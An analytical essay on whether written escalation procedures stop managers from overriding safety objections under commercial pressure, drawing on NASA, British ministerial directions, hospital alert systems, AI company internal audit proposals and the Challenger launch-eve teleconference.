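# Whether written escalation procedures change decisions to override safety objections under commercial pressure

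## Overrides, objections and written escalation

Before a manager decides whether to proceed with dangerous work, organisations usually ask engineers, doctors or other specialists for a safety review. The manager usually makes the final decision, and sometimes goes ahead against the specialists' advice. A written escalation procedure requires a manager who does this to record the decision with reasons and pass it to a named higher level. Space agencies, nuclear regulators and government departments have rules of this sort, and OpenAI has written down who may approve the release of a new AI model.

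The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, reviewed six federal agencies in *Stifling Dissent* (2020) and found that a scandal or an accident had often prompted an agency to create a channel for internal objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its channel in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. NASA created a limited one after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a broader one after losing Columbia in 2003. The hope is that a manager who has to write down the reasons for an override, sign them and show them to a superior will sometimes decide differently. The hard test is commercial pressure, which here means the money, market position, contracts or time that the manager expects to lose through delay. By this definition, even a public agency with nothing to sell can be under commercial pressure if it has a launch date to meet.

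### What counts as an override

An override is a decision to proceed against the advice of a safety review or a responsible specialist. It can happen below senior management. If a middle manager hears the objection, decides to proceed and tells nobody, that is an override, and the director who later signs the launch papers may know nothing about it.

A formal dissent is an objection entered under an official procedure that requires higher management to review and answer it. Much disagreement falls short of this. In a set of training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), NASA told staff that "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" is not dissent. Team members could agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and ask for a review, and only the last choice produced a formal dissent.

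Many objections go beyond grumbling but stop short of formal dissent. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard centre, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) used the word "churn" for technical disputes that drag on unresolved. They said the most common kind arises when a programme has accepted a technical risk, strong disagreement continues and nobody has filed a formal dissent. If the engineer who disagrees is the responsible specialist, the programme has overridden a specialist's objection with no dissent on file. A count of formal dissents will therefore miss some overrides, possibly most of them.

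A waiver is written permission to proceed even though a stated requirement is not met. It need not involve an override, because every specialist may support the waiver on the grounds that the requirement makes no sense for the job. An override may also occur without a waiver, as when an engineer objects to a launch that meets every requirement and a manager launches anyway.

Overriding a safety objection can be the right decision. The best counts come from hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. Clinical reviewers later judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, often because the patient had tolerated the drug before or because the doctor planned to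 monitor for trouble. Software alerts are much cruder than objections from an engineer who knows the machine, so the percentages do not carry over to rocket launches. But they do show that a procedure can't be judged by how few overrides it leaves, since a good one stops bad overrides and allows sound ones.

### The parts of a procedure

A complete procedure has a trigger, a record, reasons, a named signatory, a route to higher authority and a deadline. The British government has an unusually complete one, although it protects public money rather than lives.

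Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses its resources. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, this official tests significant proposals against four standards: regularity (roughly, legal and budgetary authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails a standard and cannot be fixed, but the minister wants to proceed, the official must ask the senior minister for a formal written direction, signed by the minister. An oral direction must be confirmed in writing. The request must name the standard that the proposal fails, so the record includes the official's reasons for objecting. The official then carries out the direction "without further ado" and copies the papers to two parliamentary committees, the state's chief auditor and the Treasury. The direction is then published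 unless the public interest requires secrecy. The Treasury asks for all this to be done "promptly" but sets no number of days.

Because a minister heads the department, escalation here goes outside it. This leaves documents from which an outsider can later reconstruct who knew what and who decided. The Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank, points out that a direction also makes the minister, rather than the official, accountable for the spending.

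The US military's procedure has the same parts, but the hazard itself triggers it, so no one has to object first. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the Defense Department's system safety standard, explained that someone must formally accept each known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. A programme manager may accept a low or medium risk, but a more senior executive must accept a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official must accept a high one. A representative of the future users must concur before a serious or high risk is accepted.

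Gill also noted that the standard had dropped the term "residual risk", the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, because of the policy on when risk must be accepted. The change makes sense because crews often test or use equipment before every safeguard is ready. Someone who signed only for the residual risk would be accepting a smaller risk than the one those crews face.

An escalation procedure probably fails most easily because of its timing or its trigger. A signature after the launch comes too late to change the decision, though people can still use it to assign blame. If the procedure begins only when someone files an objection, the manager has nothing to sign when the objector stays quiet.

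### From notice to hard stop

Procedures with all six parts can still differ greatly in how much they constrain a manager. The weakest only require the manager to notify somebody. Stronger ones require a justification, and still stronger ones require agreement, for instance from a technical authority, a specialist whose approval the project needs and who does not report to its manager. NASA (2023) appoints and funds its technical authorities separately from the projects they oversee, and requires their formal concurrence when a manager accepts a safety risk. The strongest procedures use a hard stop, a control that blocks the action until someone other than the person proposing it releases it. This prevents a manager from going ahead without agreement and taking the consequences, which is still possible when only a rule requires agreement.

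Freeman and Rossi (2012) made a similar ranking in law, of the ways the US Congress gets one federal agency to consider another's views before acting. In the weakest form, the agency "may consult" the other, which it could have done anyway. Successively stronger forms require it to consult, to publish a response to the advice, or to follow the advice unless it can show that doing so would conflict with its legal duties. In the strongest form, it needs the other agency's consent.

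Freeman and Rossi's most useful finding for safety procedures is that advisers can have more power in practice than on paper. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials about major projects, but formally the officials only advise. Freeman and Rossi argue that this advice can work as a veto, because an agency that disregards it risks penalties and defeat in court. They add that a procedure can have the same effect just by being burdensome enough.

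Hospital software separates the levels of override more clearly, though papers define "hard stop" differently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of such software, distinguishes passive alerts, which a doctor only acknowledges, from soft stops, which may ask for a reason, and hard stops, which block an order that falls outside the guidelines. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop may be overridden, but only after significant action such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before continuing. If the prescriber can clear an alert alone by ticking a box, it requires acknowledgement at most, even if it is called a hard stop.

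A hard stop, the strictest of these controls, can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a case in which an alert close to a hard stop caused clinically important delays to treatment. Anyone who installs a hard stop is betting that the reviewer will be available in time and will be right more often than the person it blocks.

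Channels for objectors also differ in what they require of the objectors' superiors. POGO separates channels that report dissent from channels that resolve it. The best-known reporting channel is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War. It informs leaders that a diplomat disagrees but requires them to do little about it. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, has compared it to a shredder. A 2013 message about confused lines of authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan did reach the secretary of state, but POGO considers such successes rare.

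A resolving channel must end in a decision on the disputed point. POGO found these channels mostly where disputes are technical, as at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and judged them slower but much more likely to lead to identifiable changes. It based that judgement on documents and interviews, because many agencies do not publish even how often employees use their channels. Technical disputes may also be easier to settle than disputes over foreign policy.

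### A simple model of the decision

A small piece of arithmetic shows how a written procedure could change a decision, and how it could fail to. Let *G* be the manager's gain from proceeding on time, *p* the manager's own estimate of the chance of failure, and *L* the loss the manager would bear if it failed. A manager who weighs only these things proceeds when

*G* > *pL*.

All three quantities are defined from the manager's point of view, so the passengers' deaths count toward *L* only to the extent that the manager cares about them or will have to answer for them.

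The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | *G* | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Proceeds |
| Escalation reveals the engineers' estimate | 10 | 0.03 | 500 | 15 | Stops |
| A signature raises the personal stake | 10 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 15 | Stops |
| Higher pressure, engineers' estimate only | 20 | 0.03 | 500 | 15 | Proceeds |
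| Higher pressure, signature only | 20 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 15 | Proceeds |
| Higher pressure, both together | 20 | 0.03 | 1,500 | 45 | Stops |
| Shared signatures, engineers' estimate | 10 | 0.03 | 200 | 6 | Proceeds |

A procedure can work through information, by changing *p*, or through accountability, by changing *L*. Either is enough when the pressure is mild, but when the pressure doubles, the manager stops only if both operate. The last row shows how a procedure can backfire. If five people sign and each expects a fifth of the blame, or if the manager can say that a superior approved, *L* may fall below its level without the procedure. The procedure has then delivered the engineers' warning but reduced what the manager stands to lose by ignoring it.

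Dividing by *L* gives *G*/*L*, the highest chance of failure that the manager will tolerate. It is 2% in the first row. The heavier signature cuts it to about 0.7%, and the shared signatures raise it to 5%.

The two estimates of *p* can differ by a factor of about a thousand in practice. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. If *G* = 10 in the model, a manager who believes the engineers stops once *L* exceeds 1,000, while a manager who believes 1 in 100,000 stops only when *L* exceeds 1,000,000. A signature is unlikely to raise the stakes a thousandfold. Feynman's figures describe the shuttle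 in general and not one disputed launch, but they suggest that accountability does little to stop a manager who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible, unless the manager's estimate of *p* changes.

The model can also include Freeman and Rossi's point about burden. If the paperwork and waiting impose a burden *c* on the manager, the condition becomes *G* − *c* > *pL*. With the first row's numbers and *c* = 6, the manager stops despite learning nothing new and facing no extra blame. A procedure that works this way discourages sound overrides as well as reckless ones.

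Real managers do not calculate with these numbers, and the model leaves out loyalty, habit and the chance to fix the fault instead of arguing about it. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) develops a fuller theory of organisational reliability, based on Martin Landau's earlier work on redundancy in administration, to examine how far NASA's structure contributed to the loss. The inequality more modestly divides the question of whether procedures work into separate questions about what managers believe, what they stand to lose and how much they gain by going ahead.

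### The missing cases

Those questions are hard to answer from the historical record because investigations follow disasters. No commission takes testimony when a manager overrides an objection and the flight lands safely, and if a manager calls off a launch after reading an objection, the only evidence may be a changed date.

Another invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that managers in each of two industries want to override an objection 1,000 times, and that 3% of overrides end in an accident. In the industry without a written procedure, all 1,000 overrides go ahead and 30 accidents follow. In the other, the procedure leads managers to drop half of their plans, so 500 overrides go ahead and 15 accidents follow. Investigators write 15 reports on the second industry, and in each they find that the manager followed the procedure and went ahead anyway. The reports would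 look much the same if the procedure had prevented nothing, so someone who reads only them will conclude that it is useless, even though it halved the number of accidents.

In 2007 training slides, NASA told staff that dissent had led to safer decisions in "numerous examples", but the only two cases it named were Challenger and Columbia, where engineers' concerns did not prevent the loss of the shuttle.

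British ministerial directions come closer to a full record because the government publishes overrides whether or not they end badly. The official collection, *Ministerial Directions*, covers the years since 2011, but it includes only cases in which a minister went ahead despite an official's warning. The Institute for Government holds that ministers who receive such a warning normally choose another option. If so, the collection leaves out the procedure's main achievement. The list of overrides is also incomplete. In *Ministerial Powers*, a Treasury reply to a parliamentary question, Murray (2026) confirmed that the government does not publish information on confidential directions.

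Even a good count is hard to interpret. The Institute for Government counted 19 directions in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the preceding decade. Ministers may have stopped fearing the procedure, or the pandemic may have raised *G* so far that a signature no longer mattered. The pandemic may also have produced many more proposals that no official could certify in time. Low counts are just as hard to interpret. Most of the dissent channels POGO examined were little used. Many employees attributed this to futility and fear of retaliation, while some former senior officials suggested that staff felt free to disagree informally.

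Hospital ordering systems largely avoid the problem because the software can log the alerts doctors obey as well as those they override, and both harmless and harmful outcomes. That is why Poly and colleagues could report rates. But a doctor's decision to dismiss an alert seldom affects a contract or a launch date.

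## Three views on whether written procedures change decisions

Lawyers, accountants and sociologists have argued for decades about what paperwork does inside organisations, and their arguments suggest three views on whether a written escalation procedure can change a manager's decision. The restraint view holds that it can, because the procedure sends the objection to more senior people, records who overrode it and takes up the manager's time. The ritual view holds that the manager decides first and completes the paperwork afterwards, so the procedure changes only the records. The veto view holds that only the power to stop the work matters, and that someone outside the manager's control has to hold it.

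Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, supplies much of the case for the veto view, but he also supports written procedures. In an interview for Kerin's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, about the 1974 disaster at a British chemical works, he said that experts should examine every temporary fix made to keep a plant running and that a qualified manager should authorise it in writing. The disagreement is over which part of a procedure changes decisions. A company that gets this wrong may adopt the forms but leave out the part that would have made them effective.

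### Written rules as a restraint

The restraint view is easy to express with the inequality *G* > *pL*. News of an objection raises the estimated danger *p*, a signature raises the personal loss *L*, and the hours spent on the form reduce the gain *G*.

Safety managers often point to industries that made written procedures compulsory. *Culture follows structure*, from England's patient-safety investigator HSSIB, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with "transformative reductions in harm", achieved by building safety management into their formal structure under regulation, including named accountabilities at the most senior level. It also argues that staff keep quiet because of the system they work in, not their character. But these industries also acquired better equipment over the same decades, so their record can't show how much the written procedures contributed.

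Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the most detailed case for written procedures at AI companies. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he adapted a model that banks and many other listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Researchers and product teams manage the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to management, check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. If a research lead wants to release a model against the advice of a safety review, the risk staff should push back, and if they give way, the auditors may still find out.

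In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explained that outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The auditors matter because the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of a risk, for instance that the method behind it is flawed.

Schuett applied this to the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which committed the companies to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate, and they might comply only superficially. Auditors could check for this by attending the meetings, interviewing staff and reading the documents. Schuett therefore accepts much of what the ritual view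 says about paperwork under commercial pressure, but proposes independent inspection as a remedy.

He also wants auditors to hear from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. This would help where a procedure takes effect only after somebody files an objection.

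*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes release gates, escalation and override controls among the things internal auditors would examine. These take relatively few resources to audit, since the work is mostly interviews and document review, and the findings stay valid longer than the results of model tests. If a company deployed a model without a required safety sign-off, the auditors could open an unscheduled review and give the board limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

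The review may be too slow to affect the decision in question. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so the review would take 40% to 50% of the time until the next release, while the public was already using the model. A yearly audit would cover about three releases. Audits on this schedule can restrain a manager mainly through the expectation of being found out, which is a matter of *L*.

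The last part of the restraint view is delay, which Schuett defends. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release for further weeks or months. He argues that this might have been in the company's interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example supports him less than it seems to, because investors saw Bard's errors at once, whereas a manager who overrides a safety objection may reasonably expect that nothing will go visibly wrong for months, if ever.

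The main problem with the restraint view is the lack of evidence, as Schuett acknowledged. He found no high-quality study of whether the three-part division of responsibility reduces risk. Yet in a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors familiar with the model said their organisations followed it. Internal audit alone has been studied more. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The same result would also be expected if audits were a ritual, because a ritual is supposed to make people feel safer.

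Critics of the model, whose arguments Schuett sets out, also doubt that information moves as it should. Risk staff may work so closely with the business side that they adopt its attitudes, and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. When several people share responsibility for a risk, perhaps none of them takes charge of it. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence the auditors.

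Schuett replies that these are reasons to design the system well, add external auditors and eventually legislate, not to do without internal auditors, and that companies "should not skip this obvious first step". This is sensible advice, since an audit costs little compared with a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the rules change decisions when a lot of money is at stake. Gomez and colleagues warn that well-designed oversight may still fail under commercial pressure unless auditors also check the technical systems. They cite Equifax, the credit bureau, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until hackers exploited them in 2017.

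### Paperwork as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has long studied how people behave when they know someone will inspect their records. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished primary risk (the danger itself) from secondary risk (the danger of blame, lawsuits or lost reputation for the person handling it). For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor suffers for having approved them.

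Power argued that organisations were putting more and more of their effort into secondary risk. Internal controls require documents that an inspector can follow, and people learn to protect themselves by complying with the form. Power did not blame them, because it is rational to defend oneself when blame has serious consequences. Each rule may be reasonable on its own, but as rules accumulate they distract people from the primary risk.

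Power was writing about controls in general, but the argument also applies to overrides. A manager who has to write down reasons may start asking which reasons will look acceptable afterwards and stop asking whether the work is safe. In the earlier table, requiring a signature stopped the manager by raising *L* from 500 to 1,500. If tidy paperwork also let the manager claim to have followed every step, and that defence averted two-thirds of the blame, *L* would fall back to 500 and the manager would proceed, even though nobody's estimate of the danger had changed.

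People who raise objections can also use the procedure to protect themselves. Power gave the example of student references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to find the information the references no longer contained. He also described an expected surge of defensive reports from accountants and lawyers under Britain's money-laundering rules. Engineers might similarly hedge their safety objections until a manager could not tell that they opposed the launch, or file so many to protect themselves that nobody noticed the serious one. Power warned that formal controls lead people to hide their opinions, or to express them only in coded language surrounded by disclaimers.

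More inspection may not solve this, because inspectors check what is easy to measure. In *The Audit Society*, Power argued that people were demanding more from audits than audits could deliver. A summary of this research for the REF, the assessment of research at British universities, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. An auditor of overrides would be similarly tempted to count missing signatures, because that is easier than judging whether a manager's reasons for launching were good.

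The sociologist Lee Clarke came to a similar view by studying disaster plans. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke recalled doing research in Valdez, the Alaskan town where the trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, and finding that it had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Clarke later told a former oil worker that the plans read "like fantasy documents", and went on to build a book around the phrase.

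Clarke's *Mission Improbable* uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have no chance of succeeding but symbolise control and order. Before the Exxon Valdez spill, several organisations had to have a plan for cleaning up a huge oil spill in the waters near Valdez. Nobody had experience of a spill that size there, so they pieced together guesses from smaller clean-ups, most of which had failed. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, described such planning as a way to reassure various groups. The planners need not be lying. Clarke points out that the reassurance may have no basis in fact because none is attainable, and that organisations would do better to admit their limits.

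An override record concerns a decision that someone is about to make, unlike a clean-up plan for a catastrophe that may never come. Clarke's argument applies best to the part of the record where a manager declares the residual risk acceptable. Engineers can check that declaration against past failures if the machine is familiar, but with a new machine they may have nothing to check it against, in which case the manager is approving a guess.

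Andrew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, hold the most general version of the ritual view. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), they distinguished the activities people carry out in the name of safety from the prevention of injury, and argued that the activities are primarily a performance. Safety itself is extremely hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of the activities instead.

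Rae and Provan divided safety activities into four kinds. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of the division, lists them as social (affirming that safety matters), demonstrated (proving it to outsiders), administrative (following rules) and physical (changing the workplace). Filling in an override form is administrative work, and showing it to a regulator is demonstrated work. The form makes injuries less likely only if it leads somebody to fix the fault, add a safeguard or stop the job.

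*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) is the closest thing to direct evidence for the ritual view. It found that safety staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, had difficulty getting physical changes made, and often could not say what their tasks were for. Line managers' objectives took priority over the staff's advice. These findings fit the ritual view, but they concern the job as a whole. Managers may treat a signed override of a specific objection differently, since it is rarer and more serious.

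The ritual view claims too much if taken literally, and its own proponents do not go that far. When his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out in 1994, Power wrote in The Independent that audits, often very demanding ones, were needed because organisations tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected that Britain had gone too far with a narrow kind of audit. Rae and Provan likewise allow that safety work may contribute to safety, and that organisations may need it to convince outsiders that they are doing enough. Power's terms also spread well beyond accounting, a success that Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, called extraordinary, but their popularity does not prove that his diagnosis is right.

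A ritual can also constrain people, because a manager who needs a presentable reason will sometimes fail to find one. British ministerial directions may restrain ministers in this way. A defender of the ritual view can answer that presentable reasons are usually easy to find when the danger is uncertain and the reader is not an expert. If so, a written justification should restrain managers most when a knowledgeable and unfriendly person will read it.

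### The power to stop the work

In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins used cases from the petroleum and mining industries and the Australian Air Force to argue that decentralised companies let production and profit take precedence over safety. Hopkins told Kerin that this happens because the technical staff who recognise a dangerous plan usually answer to relatively low-level business managers. Those managers have deadlines to meet and do not pass the objection on.

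On this account, an organisation's spending and staffing show its real priorities. *The use and abuse of culture* (Hopkins, 2018) described how railways enforce punctuality. Supervisors question late drivers, the company can fine or suspend them, and top managers receive the figures twice a day. Hopkins linked this system to the Glenbrook train crash in New South Wales, where the driver was speeding to make up time. If a railway only asked its staff to value safety, that request would have to compete with all these checks and penalties for lateness.

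Perhaps the best example against the restraint view, which recommends moving more information upward, comes from the same talk. A few months before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP trained staff there to notice and report weak signals of danger. They became good at it, but BP had allocated no extra resources for acting on the reports, so it did nothing with them, and the staff became disillusioned.

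Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* describes how the refinery's organisation made this worse. The process safety manager, who dealt with the risk of fires and explosions, had no direct line to the head of the site and reported instead to the head of health, safety and environment. That person had little interest in process safety and had an incentive scheme that measured only personal safety. The process safety manager also faced obstacles in taking concerns beyond the site.

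Hopkins would give specialists their own chain of command, ending in a chief engineer or chief process safety risk officer who answers directly to the chief executive. Senior people in that chain would judge the specialists' performance, and the specialists could not earn bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction. NASA's technical authorities are similarly independent of the projects they oversee. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, examined three situations at an oil and gas company and proposed a more centralised safety function along these lines.

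Hopkins says that bp adopted this design after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 and that process safety improved significantly. But fear could account for some of the improvement, because the accident had threatened bp's existence. In the same interview, Hopkins observed that a company changes its culture after such an accident and drifts back once memories fade and people leave.

A separate reporting line also provides no veto. It works because the chief executive can stop the business manager, so it fails when the chief executive wants to go ahead. Hopkins recognizes this limit. Top executives' bonuses depend largely on the share price, and directors often accept reassuring reports uncritically or avoid asking questions that could make them liable. When Safety Solutions, a trade publication, raised the case of a company with no support for safety at the top, Hopkins called the situation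 hopeless and suggested quitting.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argued that if an AI company's leaders are the problem, the power to stop a release has to lie with someone else. The article appeared the day after news broke that OpenAI had withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Jackson, a journalist at the newsletter Transformer, approved of the decision but worried that OpenAI was the one making it. The company with the best model stands to make a great deal of money, and some users had reacted to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies further behind have even more reason to push past safety concerns. Jackson also distrusted OpenAI's record of securing its models and disclosing incidents, and wanted regulation that would let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

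The obvious objection to Jackson's view is that OpenAI, a private company under heavy commercial pressure, made the decision that prompted the article: it chose not to release a product, apparently without anyone forcing it to. Jackson rejected the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. So outside power is not always necessary. Jackson answers that one good decision doesn't guarantee that the company will decide well next time, or that its rivals will. This is a good argument for a safeguard, but it doesn't show that nothing inside a company can work.

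A reviewer with the power to stop work may use it too often. If the reviewer gains nothing when the work goes ahead but shares the blame if it fails, *G* is zero and the condition for proceeding becomes 0 > *pL*, which no risk can satisfy, however small. Real reviewers have professional pride and want good projects to succeed, but their incentives still favour refusal. Hopkins's design limits this problem because the specialists answer to a chief executive who also wants production. Jackson's article does not discuss what is lost by wrongly blocking a safe model.

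A veto also requires resources, and Hopkins complains that governments have given safety regulators ambitious duties without always providing the means to carry them out. An outside authority will depend on the company's own documents to learn what its engineers think, so a veto may need good written records as well.

One of Hopkins's own stories supports the restraint view instead. Shell planned to have a large vessel built in a South Korean shipyard but considered the death rate in such yards unacceptable. It wrote into the contract that if anyone died, the senior manager of that area would lose the job immediately. The manager was dismissed after the first death, and according to Hopkins behaviour in the yard changed at once. The contract made *L* large and certain for a particular person without giving anyone a veto over dangerous work. The anecdote includes no figures, but it suggests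 that accountability can work when managers believe in the penalty, although signing an override form seldom carries such a definite one.

### Where the views part

Evidence could settle much of this dispute, because the three views imply different answers to five questions. None of these writers set out predictions question by question, so the ones below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Restraint | Ritual | Veto |
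|---|---|---|---|
| Does the objection reach the person who decides? | Usually, if a rule names the recipient and sets a deadline | It arrives hedged, or buried among defensive filings | Only if the objector does not answer to the manager who wants to proceed |
| Does a recorded dissent alter the choice? | Often enough to show up in a count of changed plans | Rarely; the manager adds a rationale and proceeds | Only if someone independent can withhold approval |
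| Does writing reasons alter the choice? | Yes; managers hesitate to sign weak reasons | It alters the wording | Hardly, if the writer still has the final say |
| Does a board help? | Yes, if it has sources other than the executives | It receives reassurance and adds a signature | For Hopkins, if it backs independent specialists; on Jackson's argument, not reliably, since it belongs to the same company |
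| Do records deter or silence? | They deter managers, who expect someone to find out | They teach everyone to write defensively | Neither, mostly; silence depends on who controls the objector's career |

The most useful cases for testing whether information alone is enough are those in which a manager received an objection intact and went ahead anyway. They would be evidence that it is not, but a manager can receive a warning without recognising it as one. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch, for example, describes how NASA came to accept as normal the damage that should have alarmed it.

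A recorded dissent that changes a decision favours the restraint view only if the dissenter had no power to block the work. If nearly all successful dissents come from specialists whose approval the project needed anyway, the veto view explains them better. The effect of writing reasons is easier to isolate, because psychologists who study accountability can randomly choose which participants in an experiment are told they will have to justify their choices. If people choose differently when they expect to give reasons, but not when they learn of the requirement after choosing, then writing can restrain them. In that case, a company's form will be only a ritual if managers can fill it in after deciding.

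Schuett and Hopkins have similar views on boards. Both think directors need information that has not passed through the executives. If a board had such information and still approved a reckless decision, that would count against both of their views, but it would be less surprising on Jackson's.

Whether written records deter managers from overriding objections or silence engineers is the hardest question to test, because one procedure can do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers plan 100 dangerous launches. Without a written procedure, engineers object aloud to 80 of them and persuade the manager 25% of the time, which stops 20 launches. With a procedure, managers take objections more seriously and accept 40% of them, but some engineers fear having their names on file, so they object to only 50 launches. That also stops 20. Anyone who looked only at the objections would see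 the success rate rise from 25% to 40% and conclude that the procedure was working, although the same number of dangerous launches went ahead.

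## Whether the objection reaches the person who decides: Challenger and Columbia

An objection can't change a decision if the person who decides never hears it. NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, after engineers raised concerns that got only partway up the organisation. Written procedures for passing problems upward existed both times, so the accidents show how such procedures can fail.

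Most of the evidence on Challenger is sworn testimony, published with the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The witnesses described their own part in the disaster and contradicted each other on several points.

### The night before the launch

NASA managed the shuttle at four levels. Contractors, at the lowest level, certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres were the next level up, followed by the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and then the head of space flight at headquarters, Jesse Moore. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the solid rocket motors under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

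Each motor came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F and soot blew past some of the primary ones. The forecast for Challenger's launch on the morning of 28 January 1986 was about 26°F.

NASA itself first raised the subject early in the afternoon of 27 January, when a Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. By 5:45 pm, Thiokol's engineers were discussing it with NASA by telephone. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz didn't, and later confirmed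 to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to escalate.

A larger teleconference began at 8:45 pm, using charts Thiokol had faxed to the NASA centres. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had been working on the seals, explained that a cold O-ring behaved like a brick shoved into a crack rather than a sponge. He had no numbers to give when someone asked for them. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the written recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

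The Marshall managers challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

Mulloy's complaint helps to explain how much a delay would have disrupted. For this flight alone, the disruption would probably have been small. Another Marshall manager expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday, two days later, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, suggested waiting for the afternoon. But a 53-degree limit would have applied to later flights too, so Mulloy was weighing the winter's schedule against the engineers' doubts.

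Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching again, using photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided without polling the engineers to recommend the launch.

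Lund later testified that NASA's questions had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready, but that night Lund tried to show that it would fail, and couldn't. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". McDonald had been at Marshall the week before to negotiate a further contract. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference, and Mulloy and Hardy denied that anyone had pressed them to launch.

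At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald, Thiokol's representative on site, expected to have to sign it and refused. Kilminster signed instead and faxed it from Utah at about 11:45 pm.

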